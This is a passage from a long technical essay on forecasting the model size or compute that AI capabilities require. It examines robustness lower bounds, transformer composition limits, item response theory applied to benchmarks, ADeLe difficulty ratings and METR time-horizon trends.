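The predictions for model size were less accurate. Their dimension of 15.6 for a collection of web text gives an exponent of 0.13, but Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.076. Halving the loss takes a model 220 times larger with the predicted exponent and 9,100 times larger with the measured one. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34, which applies after subtracting the unavoidable loss E, would imply a dimension of only about 6.

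A low intrinsic dimension therefore makes the predicted rate of improvement believable, but it isn't enough to calculate how large a network must be. The constant in front of ε^(−d/s) depends on the shape of the data and is unknown. The measured dimension also describes a whole collection of text instead of one task, and measuring it requires a trained language model.

### The law of robustness

One proof has led to a numerical projection for a named ability. Image classifiers can be fragile, so that a change to a few pixels too slight for people to notice makes them give a different answer. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied how large a network must be to fit its training data without this weakness. They measured fragility by the Lipschitz constant, L, the fastest rate at which the output changes as the input changes. For n training examples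 in d dimensions and a network with p parameters, they proved that

L ≥ constant × √(nd/p)

Fitting 1,000 examples normally takes about 1,000 parameters. If the examples have 100 dimensions, fitting them smoothly takes about 100,000 parameters. With only 10,000, the network's Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit change in input, must be about three times as high as with 100,000.

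The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function have nearly the same value on almost all inputs. A given smooth function therefore has only about an e^(−nd/L²) chance of matching n randomly varying labels. A family of functions must have about e^(nd/L²) members to have a realistic chance of containing one that matches. A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, so p must be at least about nd/L².

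This lower bound is about what a network can represent, and it applies only to networks that fit the labels more closely than the noise in them justifies. Unusually, there is a matching upper bound, since a function that stores every example and places a smooth bump on each takes n(d+1) parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. They assumed an effective dimension of 15 to 150 and predicted a minimum of 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy on deliberately altered images jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. The prediction was roughly right, although a network below the predicted minimum already did fairly well.

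Bubeck and Sellke projected that good robust models for ImageNet, which has 14 million images of about 200,000 numbers each, would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained for robustness at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke called this discussion highly speculative, and their projection depends mostly on the effective dimension they chose for the data. Dividing the projected parameter counts by the number of images gives a dimension of about 700 to 7,000, but they also mention a published estimate of 40. With that estimate, the minimum would be 560 million parameters, which existing networks had already reached. They had a reason to use a higher dimension, since data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions, but they had not measured this effect.

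Later work has mostly extended the theorem rather than tested the projection. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) describes new proofs and limits in its account of related work, but no check of the ImageNet figure. One proof, in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022), drops the assumption of isoperimetry but also loses the factor d, which would make the minimum for ImageNet around 14 million parameters. Peter also describes work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of network becomes robust once it has about nd parameters but another stays fragile at every size, so reaching the projected size would not guarantee robustness.

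Peter's paper gives the constants that the short formula omits. With L = 1 and the other quantities set to make the bound as strong as possible, his theorem guarantees a minimum of only about nd/1,000,000 parameters. By this calculation, which is not Peter's, the proven minimum is 10,000 to 100,000 parameters for ImageNet, instead of 10 to 100 billion, and fewer than ten for MNIST. Peter did not try to make the constants tight, so the true minimum may be far higher. But the projection of 10 to 100 billion assumes that the omitted constant is about 1, which nobody has proved.

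### Looking up one fact to find another

Lower bounds for transformers mostly concern function composition, or using the answer to one question to answer another. For example, a prompt might list the mothers of n people, then the professions of those mothers, and then ask for the profession of John's mother. A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, several attention heads let a token collect a weighted average of information from other tokens.

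Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single layer cannot do this reliably if

H(d + 1)p < n log2 n

where H is the number of heads, d is the number of values each head passes on and p is the number of bits per value. The left side is the most information that the final token can receive from the list of professions. The layer collects it before it has worked out who John's mother is, so it would need the whole list, and an arbitrary list takes n log2 n bits.

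A layer with 32 heads, 128 values per head and 16-bit precision can pass on about 66,000 bits, which is enough for a list of about 5,300 people. A list of 10,000 people takes 133,000 bits, so the layer must get at least 17% of questions wrong. Avoiding these errors takes 65 heads. In the usual design, where a layer's width is the number of heads times the values per head, going from 32 to 65 heads raises the number of parameters that control attention from about 50 million to 200 million.

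A second layer removes the problem, because the first layer can find that John's mother is Helen and the second can look up Helen's profession. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extends this to any fixed number of layers, L, by using longer chains of lookups. An L-layer transformer that reads left to right needs a width that grows as a power of the prompt length, n, while one with L + 1 layers needs a parameter count that grows only as a power of log n. If every token can attend to the tokens on both sides, about log L layers are enough. For these tasks, the number of layers and the direction of reading matter far more than the total number of parameters.

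Chen and colleagues proved that L layers fail when Hdp is at most n^(2^(−4L)). The exponent is 1/16 for one layer and 1/256 for two. For the layer size in the example above, the two-layer proof applies only to prompts of at least 10^1,233 tokens, so it doesn't limit any system that anyone could build. Peng and colleagues describe a similar gap between proof and practice in older work. Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers cannot recognise parity or properly nested brackets, but the proof seems to apply only to unrealistically long inputs, and other researchers have built transformers that recognise both reliably. The failures that Laber and colleagues measured on strings of a few hundred symbols must have other causes.

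Chain of thought weakens these bounds further, because the model can look up one link at a time. Chen and colleagues showed that a single layer with very few parameters can complete a chain of L lookups by writing L steps, so the model can be smaller but must write more text. For long enough chains, Peng and colleagues proved that one layer must write a number of steps at least proportional to √(n/Hdp), so a list 100 times as long raises this minimum tenfold.

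### Adders with hand-set and trained weights

Building a network that does the task also proves an upper bound on the smallest size needed. The leaderboard kept by Papailiopoulos lists such networks for adding ten-digit numbers. The smallest has 10 parameters when they are set by hand and 62 when they are trained.

An earlier hand-set entry, *TinyAdder*, has only 36 parameters. It makes attention weaken with distance at a rate of log 10, so each digit counts ten times as much as the next. Attention can then turn a row of digits into the number they represent without learning the value of each place. The low parameter count also depends on high numerical precision, because the network runs with 64-bit numbers and a ten-digit number would not fit exactly into 16 bits. The count of 36 leaves out direct copies of a value.

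The trained networks shrank for similar reasons. The 62-parameter network places the ten digits along an arc described by three parameters instead of learning a separate vector for each digit, and it uses the same weights in several places. Its training method was generic, as the rules require, but its designer tailored the network to the task by building in the order of the digits.

Better designs have reduced the size of trained networks to fewer than about 80 parameters. Several early contributors had seen accuracy collapse below about 800, which could easily have been mistaken for the minimum for the task. Papailiopoulos also notes that trained one-layer networks did better than two-layer networks with the same number of parameters. This is consistent with the proofs about depth, because an adder writes its answer one digit at a time and can read back what it has written.

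### Why proofs rarely produce forecasts

Lower bounds usually assume arbitrary inputs, while real tasks have patterns that a network can use. Peng and colleagues assume that any person could have any of n professions. If there were only two professions, equally common, listing the professions of 10,000 people would take 10,000 bits instead of 133,000, and their proof would no longer rule out the 32-head layer. The proof can also underestimate the size needed, because it allows for much more efficient encoding than attention performs. A real layer may therefore fail well before it reaches the proven limit.

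Some results also depend on unproven conjectures. Peng and colleagues show that, if a widely accepted conjecture about computer memory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve certain logic problems at every length. Even then, nobody knows how long a problem must be before the limit applies.

The larger obstacle is that every proof starts from an exact statement of the task, such as a grid of points, a smooth function or a table of facts. A forecaster who wants to know when a model could draft a sound contract has no n or d to put into the formulas. Smoothness is just as hard to specify. Havrilla and Liao assume s = 1 for language and say a better estimate would probably improve their predictions. Language may not be that smooth, since adding the word "not" to a contract barely changes the text but can reverse its meaning.

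## Can difficulty be inferred from which models fail?

A forecaster who can't state a task in mathematical terms can still record which models succeed at it. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, turns such a record into a difficulty for each question and an ability for each test-taker. Suppose that three models of the same design attempt four questions 100 times each, with these invented results:

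| Model | Question A | Question B | Question C | Question D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 27% | 12% | 0% |
| Medium | 73% | 50% | 27% | 0% |
| Large | 88% | 73% | 50% | 0% |

The pattern in the first three columns is easier to see in natural log-odds. A success rate of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2, while 27% and 12% become −1 and −2. Every model's log-odds are 1 lower on question B than on question A, and the medium model's log-odds are 1 higher than the small model's on each of the three questions. If the models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and the questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, then ability minus difficulty gives all nine log-odds.

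The general formula is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

where P is the chance of success, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is the steepness, or how sharply success depends on the gap between the two. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The simplest version, the Rasch model, sets a to 1 for every question, as in the table. With real data, a program searches for the values that make the recorded successes and failures most probable.

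The models don't all have to take the same test. If a fourth model tries only question C and succeeds 73% of the time, its ability must be 2, and the formula predicts it would get question A right 95% of the time. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any of the predictions.

### Adding model size to the formula

Suppose the three models have 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. Their ability rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in size, which is a case of

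θ = α + β log10 N

with α = −10 and β = 1. (These constants have nothing to do with the α and β in the loss formula.) Putting this into the first formula and solving for the needed size gives

log10 N* = (b − α + ln(P/(1 − P))/a) / β

Take a question with b = 2 and a = 1. For a 50% success rate, the term with P is zero, so log10 N* is 12 and the model needs 1 trillion parameters. For 80%, that term is ln 4, or 1.39, and the needed size rises to about 24 trillion. The next table varies the constants while keeping θ = 0 at 10 billion parameters:

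| Constants | Size for 50% success | Size for 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1, a = 1 | 1 trillion | 24 trillion |
| β = 0.8, a = 1 | 3.2 trillion | 170 trillion |
| β = 1, a = 2 | 1 trillion | 4.9 trillion |

For the 50% target, this is the straight-line rule log10 N* = c + d/s, where s = β. Lowering β by a fifth triples the model size needed for 50% success and multiplies the size needed for 80% success by seven. The steepness a determines how much larger a model must be to reach a higher success rate.

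### Does ability rise steadily with scale?

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) fitted item response models to the answers that 6,612 saved versions of language models, with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, gave to 37,682 multiple-choice questions. Ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The paper doesn't fit ability to parameter count, but if training text grows in proportion to model size, a tenfold increase in size takes a hundredfold increase in compute. β, the ability gained per tenfold increase in size, is then twice the ability gained per tenfold increase in compute.

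Truong and colleagues also tested whether ability carries over from easy questions to hard ones. They split each benchmark in half by difficulty, measured each model's ability on the easy half alone, and predicted how scores on the hard half would rise with compute. The predictions were close. But the researchers already knew how difficult the hard questions were, because they had calibrated them on the answers of other models, some as large as the models whose scores they were predicting. They were predicting how new models would do on known questions, whereas a forecaster usually has a new task.

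The method found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag or WinoGrande, the last of which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks, whose questions are nearly all equally difficult and so show little about differences in ability.

Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated score for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They treat each benchmark as one long question and use a model's average score in place of P. Their data set had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs, and the formula connects models that never took the same test. With WinoGrande's difficulty set to zero, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60 and its successor GPT-5 had 2.65. (The public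 index uses the same method with a different range of numbers.)

Ho and colleagues related ability to training compute, F, with

ability = k ln F + constant

They estimated k within three generations of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, because models of one generation share the same training methods. The three values were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. On that average, closing the gap of 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5 through compute alone would take about 520 times as much compute. With the highest k it would take 190 times as much, and with the lowest 6,300. (These multiples are not in the paper.)

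The model size implied by the compute estimate depends on the amount of training text. With 520 times the compute, the model would be 23 times larger if the text grows in proportion to the model, or 520 times larger if the amount of text stays fixed. Ho and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 gave such a low k and are suspicious of it, but they found no strong reason to leave it out.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's observational scaling laws (2024) also use existing scores. According to Zhou and colleagues, the method breaks many models' benchmark scores down into a few underlying abilities, each of which rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A forecaster can use it to predict how a new member of a known model family will score on a benchmark already in the data, but not on one that no model has been tested on.

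### Models with tools

For an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, success also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split ability into two parts that add up:

P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)

They fitted this to the results of four programming benchmarks. Few complete agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but individual models and scaffolds often do, so the split let them put the benchmarks on one scale. Their predictions for new pairings of a known model with a known scaffold beat a baseline that used only each task's average success rate.

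The split matters for model size because a better scaffold can substitute for a larger model. In the invented example with β = 1, a scaffold that adds 1 to ability cuts the needed size tenfold. Ge and colleagues did not include size in their formula, though, and the formula can't predict the ability of a model missing from the data. They also cite BRIDGE, which links difficulty estimated from successes and failures to the time people take to complete the tasks.

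### The question every model fails

All three models in the first table failed question D on all 100 attempts. This result becomes more probable as the question's difficulty, b, increases, so the best-fitting value of b is infinite. Adding a penalty for extreme values makes the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends on the penalty. Ho and colleagues use such a penalty and still think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where most models score close to zero.

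The failures do set a lower limit on question D's difficulty. If the large model's true success rate on the question were above 3%, it would have had at least a 95% chance of succeeding once in 100 attempts. Its rate is therefore probably lower, which puts b above 4.5 and the size needed for 50% success above 300 trillion parameters. Nothing in the table sets an upper limit. Forecasters predicting when models will first manage a task usually lack one too, so this is the most serious objection to inferring difficulty from failures.

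One reply is to give partial credit. Truong and colleagues scored each answer by the probability the model gives to the correct option, instead of marking it right or wrong. That probability can rise from 1% to 5% while the model keeps choosing a wrong option. In a simulation with 100 questions, this scoring let them recover the difficulties almost perfectly from two test-takers, while right-or-wrong marks required at least 64. The simulated probabilities contained very little noise, so partial credit would help less with real data. It also requires a known correct answer, as in multiple-choice questions. If the task is to write a sound contract, thousands of different texts could be correct, and the probability a model gives to any one of them may be weak evidence of whether it can write one.

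Another reply is to let models try many times, since a single success makes the difficulty estimate b finite. Truong and colleagues collected up to 2,500 attempts per question from 12 models, but removed the questions with extremely low success rates because these didn't help distinguish the models.

Even one success in 2,500 attempts leaves the needed size very uncertain. That rate is a log-odds of −7.8, which puts the question's difficulty 7.8 units above the model's ability if the question's steepness is 1, but only 3.9 units above if the steepness is 2. With β = 1, the two needed sizes differ by a factor of about 8,000. Estimating the steepness requires several models that succeed at different rates, and by the time those models exist, the task is no longer out of reach.

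### Rating a task by its content

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by rating the difficulty of a question before any model attempts it. Their system, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in Nature in April 2026. Of its 18 scales, eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

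Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with a written description and three example questions for every level. Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply these descriptions to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They compared its ratings on a sample with a consensus of five people. The agreement index averaged 0.86, and 0.7 usually counts as good.

At level l, a group of 10^l people should have a better than 95% chance of containing at least one who gets the answer right, so about 3% of people could answer a level-2 question and about 3 in 100,000 could answer one at level 5. Each level up, a tenth as many people could answer, but the number of parameters a model needs doesn't necessarily grow by a constant multiple.

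To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions rated no higher on any other scale. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-curve. The ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. This score depends only on the model's own answers, whereas in item response theory, adding new models to the data can shift all the abilities and difficulties.

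For example, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, the school word problems, rate 2 and 1 on those scales, and the model got 90.5% right. On the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with ratings around 4 and 5, it got 13.3%. It scored lower on GPQA, a set of science questions, than on the easier OlymMATH problems (59.1% versus 61.8%), even though GPQA demands less reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the scientific knowledge that GPQA requires.

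### How well the ratings predict success

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the ratings alone which questions the model would get right. They scored each classifier by the chance that it gave a higher probability of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it answered wrongly, so guessing would score 0.5. For comparison, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to make the same predictions from the question text.

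On new questions from familiar tasks, both methods scored 0.84. On tasks left out of the training data, the ratings scored 0.81 and the Llama model 0.79. On benchmarks left out entirely, the ratings scored 0.75, while the Llama model's accuracy fell much further. The ratings did worse on new benchmarks mostly when predicting the results of reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models.

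These are good results for tasks the classifier has never seen, and they are the best evidence that raters can judge difficulty from content. But some of the accuracy comes from features that have little to do with ability. A classifier using only a question's unusualness, length and guessability also predicted success fairly well. And each classifier learns from one existing model's answers, so it can't predict what a larger model would do.

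### From ratings to a parameter count

Forecasting a model size requires a line that relates ability to size. Zhou and colleagues plotted abilities for five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 32 billion. Ability generally rose with size, but on nearly every ability scale, the gain from the second-largest model to the largest was smaller than earlier gains.

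A smaller gain could simply mean a smaller increase in size. The Llama models' overall success rates on ADeLe allow a rough check, which is not in the paper:

| Parameters | Success rate | Log-odds | Gain per tenfold increase since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 21.6% | −1.29 | |
| 3 billion | 37.8% | −0.50 | 1.7 |
| 11 billion | 46.3% | −0.15 | 0.6 |
| 90 billion | 64.5% | 0.60 | 0.8 |
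| 405 billion | 68.3% | 0.77 | 0.3 |

The slowdown remains after allowing for the size of each step, though faulty questions may lower the scores of the strongest models. Over the whole range, the log-odds rise by an average of 0.79 for each tenfold increase in model size. If the largest model solves 12% of a new set of problems, extrapolating with this average slope gives about 140 trillion parameters for a model that would solve half of them. Using the slope of the last step instead gives about 2 × 10^19 parameters, more than 100,000 times as many.

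Another problem is that the rating scale ends at "5+", so a task with that rating could belong at level 5 or level 9. If ability rose by one level per tenfold increase in model size, a level 9 task would need a model with 10,000 times as many parameters as a level 5 task. Zhou and colleagues intend others to extend the scales upwards, but nobody can check a new level against models until some models succeed at tasks on that level.

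The measured abilities of the strongest models also depend partly on an assumption. Because the questions stop at "5+", Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and give it half the total weight in fitting each curve. By their definition, a level 20 question would take a group of 10^20 people to answer. It is safe to assume that models would fail such a question, but there are no data on the curve's shape between levels 5 and 20.

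### Is one ability number enough?

The size formula assumes that each model has a single ability. Ho and colleagues found that this works well on average. Their formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. But Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Burnham, also at Epoch AI, analysed much the same data and found that two numbers accounted for most of the variation, one for general ability and one for a profile typical of Claude, with strong programming but weak vision and mathematics.

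Other researchers have found different numbers of underlying abilities in language models. Zhou and colleagues describe one study that found three and another, months later, that found one. They think the results probably differ because the studies sampled different models.

A single number for ability may be a poor guide to the effect of size, even when it fits existing models well. Developers have increased parameters, training text and compute together while also improving their methods, so most abilities have risen at the same time. But size seems to matter more for knowledge than for reasoning, as Zhou and colleagues' results suggested. Suppose that general ability rises by 0.8 for each tenfold increase in size, but reasoning rises by only 0.4. A task that requires reasoning 2 units beyond the largest model's ability would then need a model 100,000 times larger, while a forecast based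 on general ability would be about 320 times.

No single ability can explain why Laber and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model beat the 14-billion one at adding numbers but lost to it at finding items in a list. Fitting a separate line for each of several abilities would solve this. The forecast would then be the largest size that any of the task's demands requires. For example, if a task needed 30 billion parameters for its logic and 1 trillion for its scientific knowledge, the forecast would be 1 trillion. But each line has its own slope to estimate, and Zhou and colleagues' two size series contain only five and four models.

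## Can human working time serve as the unit?

A forecaster can time people on a task that every model fails, which is an advantage over item response theory, where such a task has no finite difficulty. Working time also applies to any task a person can finish, so debugging and bookkeeping can be compared on one scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses this unit to measure what models can do, and its chart of the results is probably the best-known picture of AI progress.

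### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model may take much less time.

They timed people with relevant expertise on software and AI research tasks that ranged from 1 second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). These people knew the field but not the particular project. METR averages the times of the successful attempts at each task, and uses an estimate where nobody succeeded, as ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, explains. Each model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits an S-curve to the model's results:

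log-odds of success = a − b × log2(t)

where t is the human time in minutes. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty.

Hilton reran METR's code in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* and published the constants. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, a was 4.13 and b was 0.70. The log-odds of success are zero when log2(t) is 5.9, so the 50% horizon is about 60 minutes. A success rate of 80% needs log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. The model's chance of success on a four-hour task is about 20%.

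By the same arithmetic, the human testers in Hilton's table have a 50% horizon of only about 90 minutes, because they failed many of the longer tasks. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts, instead of averaging only the successes, raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

### The current readings

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Kwa and colleagues estimate that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. When METR (2026) introduced a revised task set, Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals.

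METR extended the measurement in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier readings. Kwa and colleagues measured 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and reaching 40 hours from there takes about four and a half doublings in roughly a year and a half.

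The estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

### Do models find the same tasks hard?

Human working time is useful for sizing models only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tested this by estimating difficulty from models' successes and failures alone. It combined METR's results on 170 tasks with results from four other benchmarks covering programming, machine learning contests, office work and computer security. Only 51% of the possible model-task pairs had a result, but randomly deleting half of those results barely changed the difficulty ranking.

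On the METR tasks, estimated difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. The fit still leaves a lot of scatter. If the times are spread evenly on a log scale from 1 second to 16 hours, the typical error is about a factor of four in human time.

Liu and colleagues then used the line to predict human times on the other benchmarks. For 92% of the security tasks they tested, the prediction was between half and twice the recorded time of the first person to solve the task. They also found that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months. This supports METR's trend, although the result isn't fully independent because METR's timings calibrate the scale. The horizon lengths agree less well than the trend. The best model, a version of Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about two hours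 on BRIDGE, while METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was about five hours.

Like other item response methods, BRIDGE can't reliably estimate the difficulty of tasks that no model has solved. For this reason, Liu and colleagues left out the security tasks that no model solved. A forecaster still needs someone to time people on such tasks.

### From human time to training compute

Both trends run over calendar time, and developers changed much besides model size during those years, so a doubling every six or seven months doesn't show how much of the gain came from size. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replaced the date with compute. They start from

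Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the 50% horizon, C is training compute and A measures how good the training methods are. Doubling A is worth as much as doubling C.

They assume that methods improve through experiments, and that the supply of compute for experiments limits the pace, not the number of researchers. They also assume that compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate. After a short adjustment period, this gives

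growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more training compute with methods unchanged, and r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of experimental compute. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant. That makes F a power law:

Y = constant × (A × C)^γ

To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share their training methods. They measured the Llama horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores. After they allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Adjusting for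 how each model divided its compute between parameters and text raised this to 95%. They estimated γ at about 0.454. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive, and the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

With γ = 0.454, doubling the horizon takes 2^(1/0.454), or 4.6, times as much compute. Suppose a forecaster wants a model that completes tasks of a working month (160 hours) half the time, and starts from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6. The horizon must grow 13.3 times, so the new model needs

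13.3^(1/0.454) ≈ 300

times the training compute. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 5.3 hours, the answer would be about 1,800 times, and if it were 66 hours, about 7 times. Aiming for 80% success instead of 50% raises the central figure to about 6,400, if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An error of a factor of four in the human time, like the scatter in BRIDGE, changes the compute 21-fold.

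All these multiples apply only if the methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that A grows 3.5-fold a year, which would cut the multiple of 300 to 86 after one year. The 95% interval for that growth is wide, from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

The main forecast concerned a slowdown in compute growth. OpenAI's own spending projections imply that this slowdown will start in about 2028, which, according to the formula, would delay the month-long horizon from 2029 to 2033. If γ falls as compute rises, as the levelling-off may indicate, the delays would be longer.

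If the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months instead of seven, the formula implies that compute is growing nearly twice as fast as before, unless something else is driving the gains. AI systems could be speeding up the research itself, but the assumption about experiments rules this out. Newsroom America reports a METR finding that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. The evaluators disclose in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

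### Why the step to parameters is weaker

As with Epoch AI's index, the model size implied by a compute estimate depends on how the developer divides the compute between a larger model and more training text. With 300 times the compute, a model would be about 17 times larger if the text grows in proportion to the model, 300 times larger if the amount of text stays fixed, and no larger if all the extra compute is used to train on more text.

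Whitfill and colleagues had this problem with their own data. Meta trained the small and large Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the larger ones had less text per parameter. The developers of the models on METR's chart probably kept that ratio closer to constant. To adjust for this difference, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that would reach the same loss. Their comparison of models on long tasks therefore relies on the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which predicts errors on text.

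Developers can also lengthen the horizon without adding parameters. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes, uses compute but doesn't change the parameter count. It has driven recent gains in programming and mathematics, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of the models at the top of METR's chart, so outsiders can't fit the horizon to parameter count directly. The figure of 17 is better read as one consequence of an assumed training recipe than as a measurement of what month-long tasks need.

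### Is a long task a hard task?

Human time can measure difficulty only if longer tasks are usually harder. There are exceptions, such as copying out a telephone directory, which is easy but takes a person weeks, and noticing the flaw in a proof, which can be hard but may take ten minutes. Researchers have proposed two reasons why longer tasks might still usually be harder.

The philosopher Toby Ord's explanation, which Hilton summarises, is that a long task is a chain of short subtasks, all equally difficult, and the model must complete every one. This is the independent-step theory with human time as the count of steps:

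chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. On this account, a long task is no harder at any point than a short one, but it gives the model more chances to fail.

Hilton's alternative is that a longer task is more likely to contain a particularly hard part, and the hardest part decides the outcome. Imagine that the task draws one random number for each unit of its length, and the model draws a number of its own that reflects its ability. The model succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Since any of the numbers is equally likely to be the highest overall,

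chance of success = h / (h + t)

The idea comes from a toy model in Jones's Hex paper. The two curves are close for short tasks but separate on long ones:

| Task length | Constant failure rate (Ord) | Hardest part decides (Hilton) |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 91% |
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 80% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 20% |
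| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 9% |

Hilton's formula predicts the steepness of METR's S-curves as well as their shape. The slope should be 1 for every model when time is in natural logarithms. The fitted slopes for 14 models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 and averaged 0.86, and noise in the human times would flatten them slightly. Ord's curve needs only one fitted constant, compared with two for METR's, and Hilton accepts that Ord's explains the data about equally well. He also points out that Ord's account leaves out models' ability to recover from small errors, and that his own leaves out failures on parts of a task other than the hardest. Ord replied that he sees his model as a first approximation and expects a better one to replace it.

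The choice of formula matters a great deal when models rarely succeed. Suppose the best model completes 1% of some class of tasks. Ord's formula implies that those tasks are 6.6 times as long as the model's horizon, and with γ = 0.454, a model that completes half of them needs about 65 times the compute. Hilton's formula implies that the tasks are 99 times as long as the horizon, and with the same γ, the required compute is about 25,000 times as much.

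If human time were a poor guide to difficulty, some other feature of a task should explain why models do better or worse than that time predicts. In 2026 a researcher looked for such features in METR's tasks. GPT-5.4 inspected each task and graded it on about 25 factors, including whether a model attempting the task could easily check its own score and whether the task needed new ideas. The researcher then compared these grades with the gap between the actual success rate and the rate the fitted curve predicted from human time, averaged over four recent models. The three factors chosen in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the opposite direction to the one expected. Among the other factors tested, only whether known approaches were enough stood out, and it did so barely, on one of three measures.

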